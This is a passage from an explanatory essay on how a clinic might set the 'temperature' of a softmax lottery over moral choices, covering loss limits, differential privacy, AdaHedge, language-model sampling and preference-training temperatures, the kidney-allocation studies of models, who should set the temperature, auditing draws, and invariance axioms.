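When measured in months, L is 12 and T is 10.9, so the probabilities don't change. But this temperature, like any that depends on the number of acts, counts duplicate acts separately and changes the odds between existing acts when the menu grows. The odds of A over B are 3 to 1 on a menu of three acts and 1,000 to 1 on a menu of a thousand. This is a smaller fault than letting bad acts take most of the probability, because it only makes the clinic more decisive.

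If the clinic doesn't know the scale of its scores, it could limit the loss to a percentage of the best score. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) provides such a guarantee by applying softmax to the logarithms of the scores. But like the proportional rule, this method needs scores with a real zero and doesn't adjust to the size of the stakes.

A limit on the average loss also allows large losses on particular days. With L at one year, the clinic still does C on about one day in 37 and loses three healthy years each time. No positive temperature can prevent this. Epasto and colleagues construct another rule, made of straight-line pieces, that never picks an act more than L below the best, so with L at one year it would never choose C.

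A more basic problem is that always doing A has an expected loss of zero, so the limit caps T but gives no reason to set it above zero. Epasto and colleagues supply a reason by also requiring smoothness, meaning that a small change in the scores should cause only a small change in the probabilities. A maximiser fails badly here, because it always does A when A leads B by an hour of healthy life, then switches to always doing B if a revised estimate puts B an hour ahead.

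McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) is credited with the proof that softmax at T = L/ln(n) keeps the expected loss within L and is smooth when smoothness is measured by ratios of probabilities. A later paper shows that, for menus of at least four acts, no other rule with the same guarantee can be smoother by more than a constant factor. This is one of the few results that favour the exponential form over its rivals without assuming a particular kind of error or cost. However, it depends on measuring smoothness by ratios. By that measure, no smooth rule can exclude large losses altogether, and if smoothness is measured by differences between probabilities instead, the straight-line rule is at least as good and sometimes better.

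Smoothness has some moral appeal, because two clinics with nearly identical estimates would give their patients nearly identical chances of each treatment. The clinics could still treat their patients very differently, since each has to choose a single treatment. So the clinic still has to decide how many healthy years it is willing to lose and what it wants in return.

### A limit on one patient's influence

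McSherry and Talwar wanted a smooth rule so that they could choose an option using people's data without revealing much about any one person. Their rule, now known as the exponential mechanism, is the softmax rule with a temperature derived from a privacy standard.

The standard is differential privacy, which Ligett (2016), in *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*, defines by comparing two data sets that differ by one person's record. The probability of any set of results under one data set must be at most e^ε times its probability under the other. A smaller value of ε (epsilon), the privacy parameter, gives more privacy. Adding random noise to a published statistic can often protect it, but as Ligett notes, this makes no sense for a choice from a list of alternatives. If the alternatives are acts, for example, there is no number to add the noise to.

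Let Δ be the score's sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the score of any act. Adding or removing a record then changes each exp(u/T) by a factor of at most exp(Δ/T). It changes their sum Z by at most the same factor. In the worst case the two changes push an act's probability the same way, so the probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/T). This equals e^ε if

T = 2Δ/ε

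In *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism*, Ted uses a poll to pick the best science-fiction books of 2020 as an example of the problem. If each reader can add at most one vote to a book's total, Δ is one vote and T is 2/ε votes.

Suppose one patient's record can change the clinic's estimate for any act by at most a tenth of a healthy year, and the clinic sets ε at 0.2. Then T is one healthy year. Including the record makes any act at most 22 per cent more likely, so someone who learns which act the clinic did finds out very little about the patient. The protection weakens if the clinic keeps drawing from the same records, because the values of ε add up. After ten draws the total is 2, and including the record can make a given series of acts up to 7.4 times as likely. To keep the total at 0.2 over ten draws, the clinic would need a temperature of ten healthy years, and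 would then choose C 28 per cent of the time.

Unlike the loss limit, this standard requires a lottery. If a clinic always chooses the best act, then as its records change one by one, a change to a single record must at some point switch its choice. That change moves an act's probability from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows. A rule without chance meets the standard only if it gives the same act whatever the records contain.

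McSherry and Talwar point out a second benefit, which is that people have little to gain by lying about themselves. At ε = 0.2, a patient who exaggerates her need can raise her expected benefit by at most 22 per cent, provided no result has negative value for her. A clinic that always chooses the highest-scoring option may give her a strong reason to exaggerate.

These are better reasons for randomising than a wish to honour every objective, but they don't depend on conflict between objectives and would apply equally to a clinic that cared only about welfare. Randomising can also lead to worse outcomes, especially on long menus. At T = 1 the expected loss on a menu of three acts is never more than about half a healthy year, but on a menu of a thousand it can exceed four years. The clinic would have to accept such losses, shorten the menu or settle for less privacy.

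The temperature keeps its meaning when the unit changes, because Δ is in the same unit as the scores. If the total gain is larger because more patients benefit, Δ stays the same and the clinic becomes more decisive. But if the gain is larger because each patient has more at stake, Δ and T grow with it and the probabilities don't change.

This can go badly wrong for someone in serious need. Suppose A's three healthy years would all go to one patient. Her record alone then changes a score by three years, so Δ is 3, and T at ε = 0.2 is 30. The clinic would do A, B and C with probabilities of 34.8, 33.7 and 31.5 per cent. It would be hiding how much she stands to gain from A, which is the fact that ought to decide the choice. Choosing ε partly means judging how much a person's need may count in a decision about her, and differential privacy was not designed for that judgement.

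### A temperature learned from past losses

The remaining method needs no target, because it calculates the temperature from experience. It comes from the theory of online learning, where a learner faces the same options in many rounds. In each round she spreads her weight over the options (called experts) before she knows how well they will do, and then learns the loss of each one. Her regret is her total loss over all the rounds minus that of the single option with the lowest total.

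She might choose the option with the lowest total loss so far. This works well if one option is consistently better, but some sequences of losses defeat it. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two options that take turns losing a point, so that the current leader always loses next. After 1,000 rounds the learner's regret is about 500.

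A strategy called Hedge avoids this by applying softmax to the past totals, weighting each option by exp(−(total loss)/T). A good fixed temperature depends on the number of rounds and the range of the losses, which the learner may not know. AdaHedge, the version that de Rooij and colleagues propose, starts from T = 0 and adjusts it as she goes. After each round, with weights w(i) and losses l(i), she calculates

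gap = (sum of w(i)·l(i)) − (−T·ln(sum of w(i)·exp(−l(i)/T)))

The first part is her expected loss. The second is a softened version of it that gives more influence to the options that did well. The gap is never negative, and it is small when the options do about equally well or when she has already put nearly all her weight on one of them. Her next temperature is

T = (sum of all gaps so far)/ln(number of options)

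which has the same form as L/ln(n), with a measured quantity in place of a tolerated loss.

Suppose the clinic must choose among A, B and C without knowing their gains beforehand. On the first day it has no record, so it chooses each with probability one third. The gains turn out to be 3, 2 and 0 healthy years, so the losses relative to the best option are 0, 1 and 3. The expected loss was 1.33 years. The softened loss is 0, because at T = 0 it counts only the best option. The gap is therefore 1.33, and the next temperature is 1.33/ln(3), or about 1.21 years. On the second day the probabilities of A, B and C are 65.7, 28.8 and 5.5 per cent. If the same losses occur again, the probabilities on the third day are 80.5, 18.6 and 1.0 per cent.

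Every loss and every gap is twelve times as large in months as in years, so T is too, and the weights stay the same. Adding a constant to all of one day's losses adds it to both parts of the gap, so it cancels. De Rooij and colleagues apply this argument to each round to prove that AdaHedge's weights are unaffected by any shift, even a different one each day, and by any rescaling that is the same for all days. But if the staff switched to months halfway through the year without converting the old records, the later days would count for twelve times as much.

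AdaHedge's probabilities don't depend on the unit used to measure losses, and a day with large losses still adds more to the cumulative totals than a day with small ones. But AdaHedge can't apply more caution on a high-stakes day, because it sets the probabilities before that day's losses are revealed.

De Rooij and colleagues also prove a limit on its regret. Let σ be the largest difference between two options' losses in any one round. With K options over R rounds, the regret is at most

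σ·(√(R·ln(K)) + (16/3)·ln(K) + 2)

With three acts and differences of up to three healthy years, this is 123 years over 1,000 days, or about 0.12 a day, and the daily figure shrinks as R grows. The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one designed by an opponent. But AdaHedge can be overcautious. A few hard rounds early on raise the temperature, which spreads the weights. This makes later gaps larger, which raises the temperature again. To avoid this loop, de Rooij and colleagues also propose FlipFlop, which alternates between AdaHedge and following the leader.

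The guarantee is not useful for a single choice. With R = 1, the formula allows a regret of 26.7 healthy years, but the clinic can lose at most 3 that day. The limit becomes useful only from about the twelfth day. For a single choice, AdaHedge picks at random from the whole menu, whatever the acts are.

Even over many days, the clinic doesn't fit the theory well. The manager knows the scores before choosing, so he or she can pick the best timetable each day and have no regret. Without those scores, the manager would later see only the results of the timetable used, but AdaHedge needs the losses of all three. Regret is also a sum over rounds, so a gain on Thursday can offset a loss on Monday. An investor bears both, but a patient who loses her appointment on Monday gets nothing back on Thursday. To use the guarantee as a moral one, the manager would have to believe that only the total over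 all patients matters.

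## Who sets the temperature in AI systems

A clinic that builds its scheduling system on a language model will find that the model already has a temperature setting, usually with a default value. This sampling temperature divides the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, which are pieces of text. A moral temperature divides the scores of acts, in a unit such as healthy years. Both temperatures are used in the same formula, but setting the sampling temperature does not set the moral one.

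### Token scores are not moral scores

Suppose a model must answer "A" or "B" with a single token, and at a sampling temperature of 1 it answers "A" with a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A sampling temperature of τ raises these odds to the power 1/τ. At τ = 2 the odds fall to 2 to 1 and the probability of "A" to 0.667. At τ = 0.5 the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the probability to 0.941. The probability changes even though nobody has scored the acts that "A" and "B" stand for.

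The scores come from a prediction task. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers and combines this list with another learned list for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts these numbers so that likely tokens get high scores. If the developers train the model on good moral judgements, the token for the better act may become likely, but so may a token that merely suits the wording of the question.

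In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two patients should receive a kidney. When they described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its usual choice in 5 of 14 cases. A patient's claim to a kidney doesn't depend on who comes first in the prompt, so the token scores reflected more than the patients' claims.

Most answers also take more than one token. Suppose the clinic's model begins its answer with "Keep" (40 per cent) or "Move" (60 per cent). "Keep" leads to act C, which keeps every appointment. After "Move" the model writes "some" (60 per cent), which means act B, or "all" (40 per cent), which means act A. At a sampling temperature of 1, C is the most likely answer.

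| Sampling temperature | Token by token: A, B, C | Softmax over whole answers: A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| 0.5 | 21.3%, 47.9%, 30.8% | 16.6%, 37.3%, 46.1% |
| 1 | 24.0%, 36.0%, 40.0% | 24.0%, 36.0%, 40.0% |
| 2 | 24.7%, 30.3%, 44.9% | 28.4%, 34.8%, 36.7% |

Lowering the temperature here makes the most likely answer less likely, because the model picks "Move" before it picks between the two answers that begin with that word. The first word works like a group of acts whose score includes a bonus for the number of acts in it. No system can avoid this by listing every answer first, because there are too many. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences.

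The effect can spread further when a model reasons in writing before its verdict or takes actions as an agent. One different token can be enough to change an agent's action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that, given the same message twice, may ask a clarifying question in one run and recommend passing the case to a person in the other.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation either. Numerical details and the other requests a server is handling at the same time can alter the token scores, and an agent may consult a database that has changed. In one case from the kidney study, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none. At a temperature of zero, it chose each of them in five of ten runs.

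### Varying the temperature in kidney cases

Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Human respondents had already faced the same choices. Each model went through the series 60 times at the default temperature of 1.

People chose against the majority in 17.3 per cent of their answers, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for the eight models in the same comparison. The human figure measures disagreement between people, whereas the models' figures measure variation between runs of one system. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that, in practice, one system often answers the same question many times. That is a good reason to report the difference, but it doesn't show that a clinic should take an action 17 per cent of the time because 17 per cent of people favour it. Each of those people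 may want the clinic to take it every time.

Raising the sampling temperature would be a poor way to close the gap. A model that splits 97 to 3 on a one-token choice would need a temperature of about 2.2 to split 83 to 17. That temperature would also apply to every other token the model writes, and some of the models were already producing gibberish at 2.

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 choices at temperatures of 0 and 2, with ten runs each. Most majority choices stayed the same. But in two cases, six models made one choice at 0 and 2 and the opposite choice at 1, often unanimously. The paper doesn't explain these reversals, which don't look like an effect of temperature. At 0 and 2, the models preferred the heavier drinker in one case, though they preferred the lighter one in similar cases. In the other, they preferred the patient with fewer dependents, though most of them usually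 preferred the one with more. If the prompts for these two cases had listed the patients in a different order in the extra runs, the results would look much like this.

A second experiment tested priorities by having the models compare eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs. Each profile's score was the share of its comparisons that it won. Temperature made little difference for most models, and Llama 3.3 ranked the profiles in the same order at all three temperatures. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores ranged from 1 to 100 per cent at a temperature of 0 but only from 46 to 53 per cent at 2, close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Yet in the first experiment the same model was unanimous in 11 of the 14 cases at 2, so temperature may not fully explain the narrow range. The paper names only two models whose ranking changed with temperature, but its results show a change in Gemini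 2.5 Pro too. At 0 and 1 that model ranked a healthy young patient who drank heavily above a healthy old one who rarely drank, and at 2 it reversed the order.

A temperature of 2 can have different effects in different models because the result depends on how far apart the token scores are. Similarly, a moral temperature of 2 means little until someone states the unit.

The third experiment added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it fairly often, but most models hardly ever did. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose it almost every time, but they often wrote gibberish, and the researchers sampled again until they got a clear decision. Four other models never chose the coin at a temperature of 0 or 2. A model that can barely form a sentence may pick the coin for no moral reason, so the change in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 should not be treated as moral hesitation.

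Training had a clearer effect. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. Accuracy in predicting held-out human decisions rose by up to about 20 percentage points. The models had never chosen the coin before training. Afterwards they did, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

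### Sensitivity to expected utility, and a study of neurons

Helzner measured both kinds of temperature in the demonstration with insurance claims and urns. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures, from menus of two to four options. Helzner then estimated each model's sensitivity to expected utility, which is 1 divided by the temperature of its choices when utility is on a scale from 0 to 1.

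For GPT-4o's bets on urns, the estimated sensitivity fell from 110 at a sampling temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. These sensitivities correspond to choice temperatures of about 0.9 and 1.9 per cent of the full range of utility. The choice temperature was therefore positive even at a sampling temperature of 0, and raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 only about doubled it. The posterior probability that sensitivity declined as the sampling temperature rose was 98 per cent for the urns and 99 per cent for the insurance claims.

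Claude's results were inconclusive. In the insurance task, Helzner calculates that the design could reliably detect only changes of about 36 points or more of sensitivity per unit of sampling temperature. GPT-4o's change in that task was about 25, so the design would probably have missed an effect of the same size in Claude.

Each model wrote an assessment of every claim or bet before it chose, and the sampling temperature applied to both steps, so the decline in GPT-4o could come from worse assessments, noisier choices or both. The scores also don't measure how moral a model is, because an agent can follow expected utility very closely and still have terrible values.

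In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined a smaller model using software that lists its most active artificial neurons and describes what each responds to. They gave the model 17 moral questions at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 0.5, and kept one answer per question at each setting. At every temperature, between 5.7 and 6.0 per cent of the listed neurons had ethics-related descriptions.

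Dasdan and colleagues say that one answer per setting cannot establish that temperature is irrelevant to the model's moral reasoning. If a model answers "A" with a probability of 0.8 at one temperature and 0.941 at another, single answers from the two settings will agree about 76 per cent of the time, despite the real difference. The measurements also combine activity from reading the question with activity from writing the answer. Sampling temperature can change only the writing activity, because the model reads the question before it samples anything. The temperatures tested stop at 0.5, well below the default of 1 in the kidney study.

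### The penalty coefficient in preference training

Developers also set a temperature during training. When they reward a model for answers that people prefer, the penalty coefficient β acts as the temperature of a softmax rule that starts from the reference model's probabilities. Because β divides the reward R of a whole answer, it is closer to a moral temperature than the sampling temperature is.

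The unit of R comes from the people who compare the answers. In the usual method, raters see two answers, X and Y, and pick the better one. The developers then fit rewards so that

P(raters prefer X) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R(X) − R(Y))))

which is itself a softmax rule with a temperature of 1. One unit of reward is therefore the difference at which raters pick the better answer 73 per cent of the time. If the reference model finds X and Y equally likely, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β:

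| Raters who prefer X | Difference in reward | Tuned model, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55.0% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90.0% | 98.8% | almost 100% |

When β is small, the model gives the same answer almost every time to a moral question on which raters split 60 to 40. This might partly explain why the models in the kidney study varied so much less than people, though the study didn't test it. A question that divides people and one on which every rater is unsure both produce a small difference in R, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart.

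When there are several rewards, each has its own unit. Suppose 95 per cent of raters agree on which of two answers is less harmful, but only 60 per cent agree on which is more honest. The differences in reward are 2.94 and 0.41, so with equal weights harmlessness counts about seven times as much as honesty for this pair. This happens because raters found harmlessness easier to judge, not because anyone decided it mattered more. Karmakar and colleagues normalised their scores before combining them because of unequal spreads like this, which a single β for the sum does not correct.

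The penalty coefficient and the sampling temperature also interact. For one-token answers, sampling at temperature τ makes the probabilities proportional to

(reference probability)^(1/τ) · exp(R/(β·τ))

so the reward has an effective temperature of β·τ. Lowering τ doesn't turn the model into a maximiser of reward, though, because it strengthens the reference model's preferences too. Suppose the reference model favours "keep" over "move" by 4 to 1, the reward favours "move" by one unit, and β is 1. The tuned model favours "keep" by 4/e, or about 1.5 to 1. As τ approaches zero it always answers "keep", although "move" has the higher reward.

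### Who controls each setting

These settings belong to different people. An operator here is an organisation, such as the clinic, that builds a service on a developer's model.

| Setting | What it divides | Who usually sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty coefficient | The learned reward of a whole answer | The developer, during training |
| Sampling temperature | The scores of possible next tokens | The operator, within limits that the developer sets |
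| Moral temperature | The scores of acts | Whoever writes the rule that draws an act |

Helzner changed the sampling temperature through developers' programming interfaces, where it is a number sent with each request, and so did Dickerson and colleagues. The permitted range varies by developer, so Helzner tested GPT-4o up to 1.5 but Claude only up to 1, the maximum Anthropic's interface allowed. Some developers have fixed the temperature for certain reasoning models, so operators cannot change it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can choose any temperature and can retrain the model with a different penalty coefficient. People who use a finished product, such as a chat application, rarely see either setting.

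An AI system has a moral temperature only if somebody builds one into it. If the clinic asks a language model for a timetable and carries out whatever it writes, no step divides moral scores by a temperature, and changing the model's sampling temperature doesn't add that step. The clinic needs a program that takes a score for each act, calculates the softmax probabilities and makes the draw. A language model could still help to estimate the scores. Its sampling temperature would then affect how noisy the estimates are, while the moral temperature would determine how strongly the draw favours acts with higher scores.

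### Who should choose the moral temperature

People who agree on every score can still morally disagree about how often the clinic should choose a worse act. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways for an artificial system to handle moral disagreements. A moral solution applies a theory or principle, regardless of what the people affected think. A compromise solution uses their views as input to a fair procedure. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence about what is right. Robinson argues that the choice between these solutions is best framed in terms of moral risk.

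A moral solution to disagreement about the temperature might be a limit on expected loss, if people could agree on one. Under an epistemic solution, the disagreement would be evidence about the right temperature. For example, if most people think the clinic should never do an act it believes to be worse, that is some evidence for a temperature of zero.

A compromise is harder to define than it looks. Suppose the manager wants a temperature of 0.5 healthy years and a patients' group wants 5. On the welfare scores of 3, 2 and 0, there are at least three ways to split the difference:

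| What they average | Temperature | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The temperatures | 2.75 | 49.2% | 34.2% | 16.5% |
| One divided by the temperature | 0.91 | 73.0% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| The two lotteries | none | 65.1% | 23.2% | 11.7% |

The probability of C varies sixfold across the rows, and the idea of compromise doesn't determine which row to use. With an odd number of people, taking the median avoids part of the problem, because the middle person is the same whether everyone states T or 1/T.

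Robinson assumes that everyone a decision affects gets equal weight. The clinic mostly has to decide who those people are and whether anyone else should have a say, and Robinson leaves both questions aside.

The developer has some claim to choose the temperature. It knows how the system behaves, can test it on far more cases than any clinic could, and can give every customer the same rule. But it doesn't know what a point means in a particular clinic, so a default of T = 1 would produce very different lotteries in clinics that use different units. The developer is therefore better placed to require a unit than to set the temperature.

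Operators know their units and their patients, and patients can hold them to account. The clinic also decides which acts are available, and the right temperature depends heavily on that choice. But it bears few of the losses from an unlucky draw, and it can interfere with the lottery in ways that are hard to notice. With combined scores of 3, 4 and 3 and T = 1, the softmax rule should select C 21.2 per cent of the time. If the staff quietly draw again whenever C comes up, and accept the second result, the figure falls to 4.5 per cent while the official temperature is still 1.

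The case for letting users choose the temperature is strong when a decision affects only them, such as when someone wants an assistant to vary its suggestions for her own weekend. But staff operate a scheduling system, and patients are the ones who lose appointments. The patients couldn't each choose their own temperature either, because a single draw determines the timetable for all of them.

User control can also be less effective than it appears. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) built *DAILYDILEMMAS*, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible acts that serve different values. They found that instructions to prioritise a particular value did not effectively steer GPT-4-turbo. That model is old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, a control labelled "more cautious" or "more decisive" gives a user no authority unless somebody has checked that it changes the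 decisions.

The remaining candidate is a public body such as a health regulator. It can represent both the people who lose from a draw and those who gain, and ensure that patients in different clinics face the same rule. This matters most when the resource is scarce and patients have nowhere else to go, as with donor kidneys. But a regulator would be slow and could hardly set a separate temperature for every menu. It could instead set a limit on outcomes, such as an expected loss of no more than half a healthy year per decision. For menus of three acts scored on welfare, this would allow any temperature up to about 1.1 healthy years, whatever unit a clinic used internally.

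Dividing the authority seems better than giving it all to one party. A public body could set the limit and list the acts that no lottery may select, and each clinic could choose a temperature within those bounds and be accountable for that choice. The developer would have to make sure the system follows the rule. This wouldn't settle how much loss is acceptable, but it would leave that decision to people who can represent the patients.

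### What they would have to disclose

A patient can't interpret a published temperature of 1 without knowing the unit, the scores, the acts on the menu, any acts that the clinic excluded beforehand and any default probabilities. The simplest useful statement gives the resulting probabilities, for instance that the clinic had a 57.6 per cent chance of doing B and a 21.2 per cent chance each of doing A and C. Similarly, Dickerson and colleagues recommend that language models used in ethically sensitive decisions show several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies, and log any decision to abstain so that people can review it. They also ask developers to state whose values a system represents and how they obtained those values.

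An auditor can't check a single draw from the probabilities alone, since any act with a positive probability could have come up. Computers usually draw with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. If the clinic records the seed, the probabilities and the program, an auditor can repeat the draw and confirm the result. The clinic must fix the seed before anyone sees the scores, or the staff could try different seeds until they found one that selected the act they wanted. It must also record every draw, including any it discards.

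If a language model supplied the scores, the auditor would need the model's version, the sampling temperature, the exact text it received, and any documents or database entries it retrieved. Even then, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed usually can't remove variation that arises inside the developer's servers. The clinic may not be able to generate the same scores again, so it should store them.

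## Which invariance conditions can hold together

An auditor checking the clinic's lottery has to know the unit of the scores as well as the temperature. A rule that gave the same lottery in every unit would be simpler to check and harder to misuse. Such rules exist, but each lacks some other property that people might want in a moral choice rule.

These are the candidate conditions:

- Invariance to a common change of scale: adding one constant to every score, or multiplying every score by one positive number, leaves the probabilities unchanged.
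- Invariance to separate changes of scale: the same, except that each objective may have its own constant and its own multiplier. The clinic could then count healthy years in months and leave the promise points alone.
- Independence from other options: the odds between two acts are the same on every menu that contains both.
- Stakes sensitivity: the rule randomises less when the difference between acts is larger.
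- Some probability for every act: no act on the menu has a probability of zero.

A further assumption is that the rule uses only the scores of the acts on the menu, so the names of the acts, the clinic's default and the acts it might face on other days make no difference. This assumption is easy to overlook, and several ways to resolve the conflict below require dropping it.

### Why every pair of acts looks the same

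If two acts have scores x and y, with x higher, subtracting y from both scores and dividing both by x − y turns them into 1 and 0. A rule that is invariant to a common change of scale must therefore choose the better act with the same probability in every such pair. If that probability is 73 per cent when the better act leads by a day of healthy life, it is also 73 per cent when it leads by a century. So this kind of invariance rules out stakes sensitivity on menus of two acts, even without independence.

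Call the odds of the better act over the worse one r. On welfare alone, A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0, so the odds of A over B, of B over C and of A over C are all r when the clinic has only those two acts to choose from. Independence carries the same odds over to the full menu, where

P(A)/P(C) = [P(A)/P(B)] · [P(B)/P(C)]

and therefore r = r · r. If every act has some probability, r is a positive number, and the only positive number that equals its own square is 1. The clinic must choose each act a third of the time. The argument works for any three acts with different scores, and acts with equal scores get equal probabilities anyway, because the rule has nothing else to go on. Choosing uniformly at random is the only rule that combines invariance to a common change of scale, independence and some probability for every act.

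Allowing zero probabilities adds two more possibilities. The odds can be infinite, which means always doing the best act, or zero, which means always doing the worst. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, work out what Luce's axiom permits once acts can have zero probability. There must be a fixed ranking of acts, only the top-ranked acts on the menu can be chosen, and the odds among those follow Luce's rule. They think it is too restrictive to require that every act have some probability, since this may allow an agent to choose acts that are plainly worse than others. A clinic that first sorts acts into forbidden and permitted, then applies softmax to the permitted ones, fits their description, but its ranking comes from the law rather than from scores. If the ranking can depend only on scores and must not change with their scale, a clinic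 that rejects both uniform choice and always doing the worst act must maximise, breaking ties with fair draws.

The same problem arises without a combined score if each objective can be rescaled separately. Suppose A is best on welfare and worst on promise-keeping, C is the reverse, and B is in between on both. Shifting and rescaling each objective turns the scores of any two of these acts into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the odds r of choosing the act that is better on welfare are the same for every pair. Again r = r · r, so either welfare decides every such conflict, or promise-keeping does, or all three acts are equally likely. The first two outcomes resemble the dictator in Arrow's theorem, although this rule is allowed to use the sizes of the scores and not just the rankings.

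The third outcome is hardly better. If we add an act D that scores 1 on each objective, A conflicts with D in the same way as it conflicts with B, so the odds of A over D equal the odds of A over B. D is therefore as likely to be chosen as B, even though B beats it on both objectives.

### Which formulas survive a weaker demand

Suppose the clinic insists on shifts but not on rescaling. With one score per act, the odds between two acts can then depend only on the gap between their scores. Write g(d) for the odds when the gap is d. If X leads Y by d and Y leads Z by e, independence requires

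g(d + e) = g(d) · g(e)

Apart from some wildly irregular functions, the only solutions are exponentials, g(d) = exp(d/T). This is softmax when T is positive, whereas a negative T would favour worse acts. The conditions leave only the temperature T open. If the clinic requires invariance to rescaling but not to shifts, the odds depend on the ratio of the scores, and the same reasoning makes them a power of that ratio. The proportional rule is the case where the exponent is 1.

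Breitmoser (2020), in *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit*, proves a version for options with several measured attributes, such as price and quality. He assumes that every option has some chance, that independence holds, that adding a constant to any attribute makes no difference, and that options with the same attributes have the same odds wherever they appear. The probabilities must then be proportional to

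exp(b(1)·u(i,1) + b(2)·u(i,2) + …)

where u(i,1) is option i's score on the first attribute and the b's are fixed numbers.

If the odds between two options shouldn't depend on where the healthy-year scale or the promise-point scale starts, or on which other options are available, then the clinic has to add the weighted scores before exponentiating. It can't exponentiate each objective separately and average the two resulting lotteries. The theorem doesn't determine the weights b. The clinic's original rule sets them at 1 per healthy year and 1 per promise point, and their ratio is the exchange rate that nobody could find.

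Breitmoser's last assumption excludes what he calls presentation effects, such as a product selling better because of its place on the shelf. Without this assumption, each option keeps its own constant, which works like the default probabilities in the models of costly deliberation.

He also notes that if the rule must ignore a separate rescaling of each attribute, but not a shift, the probabilities are proportional to a product of powers of the scores. With all powers equal to 1, the clinic's products are 3 × 0 = 0 for A, 2 × 2 = 4 for B and 0 × 3 = 0 for C, so it does B for certain. (Strictly, the result covers only positive scores, but the zeros are the limit of very small ones.) The clinic would still do B for certain if B scored only 0.1 on each objective, which makes the rule less attractive. A and C are ruled out because each scores zero on one objective, so the result depends on where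 each scale puts its zero.

Dagsvik (2018), in *Invariance axioms and functional form restrictions in structural models*, makes the general case for deriving formulas from axioms. Economists usually pick a formula because it is convenient, but his example from the theory of choice shows that plausible axioms can sometimes determine the formula completely. For moral choice, axioms are a better subject for debate than formulas, because people who have no opinion about exponentials may well have one about whether an irrelevant option should change the odds.

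### Taking the unit from outside the menu

The proof covers rules whose only input is the scores, and for those rules a gap of 1 could be a day or a century. A softmax rule whose temperature is one healthy year has the temperature as an extra input, so it can compare the gap between two acts with a fixed amount of healthy time. It therefore gives the same lottery in years and in months, which does not contradict the proof.

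This is the best case for softmax. It gives up only the idea that bare numbers should be enough, and in return it has independence, stakes sensitivity and some probability for every act. It has a further advantage when the clinic makes several decisions at once. Suppose the scores of two separate decisions simply add up. Then

exp((u(i) + v(j))/T) = exp(u(i)/T) · exp(v(j)/T)

so drawing each act separately gives the same probabilities as one draw over all the combinations. The clinic doesn't have to decide where one decision ends and the next begins.

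The drawback is that someone has to decide which difference counts as large and, when there are several objectives, how much of one is worth a given amount of another. Giving every act some probability is also of doubtful benefit unless the clinic has already removed the terrible ones.

Breitmoser shows that independence can hold under a change of unit if scores are measured against their range in a fixed wider context, which includes acts that aren't currently available. Helzner's 0-to-1 utility scale works this way. If the clinic always measures welfare against the 12-year range that includes closing for a month, the odds of B over C are 0.85 whether or not A is available. Changing the unit rescales the scores and the range equally, so the unit cancels.

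Breitmoser developed this version to fit evidence about people. Meta-analyses of bargaining and sharing experiments consistently find that decisions don't depend on how much money is at stake, and brain cells that encode the value of an option adapt to the range of values on offer. But the evidence mostly comes from comparing different people in different experiments. He suspects that somebody who faced a large decision and then a trivial one soon after might respond to the difference, and he knows of no direct test. Even if people are insensitive to the stakes, a clinic has no reason to copy them. It would still have to defend its choice of context, since a wider context makes every difference smaller and so makes every lottery more random.

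### Taking the unit from the menu

Normalising within the menu requires no outside unit and preserves both kinds of invariance, but it violates independence. When a menu contains only two acts, range normalisation with T = 1 makes the better act 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the other. If A is better than B and B is better than C, independence would therefore require odds of 7.4 (2.7 × 2.7) for A over C, but the method cannot produce odds above 2.7. Adding C to the menu of A and B therefore lowers the odds of A over B to 1.4.

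People may choose in roughly this way. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) analyse divisive normalisation, a model from neuroscience that violates independence, and cite a choice experiment that confirmed several of its predictions. That is a reason to expect such violations in human judgements, but it doesn't make them reasonable in a rule that a clinic can design as it likes. The best argument for normalising is practical, since it works immediately, even with scales that the staff have just invented. The argument against it, as before, is that the size of the stakes doesn't affect the lottery.

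### Drawing from rankings

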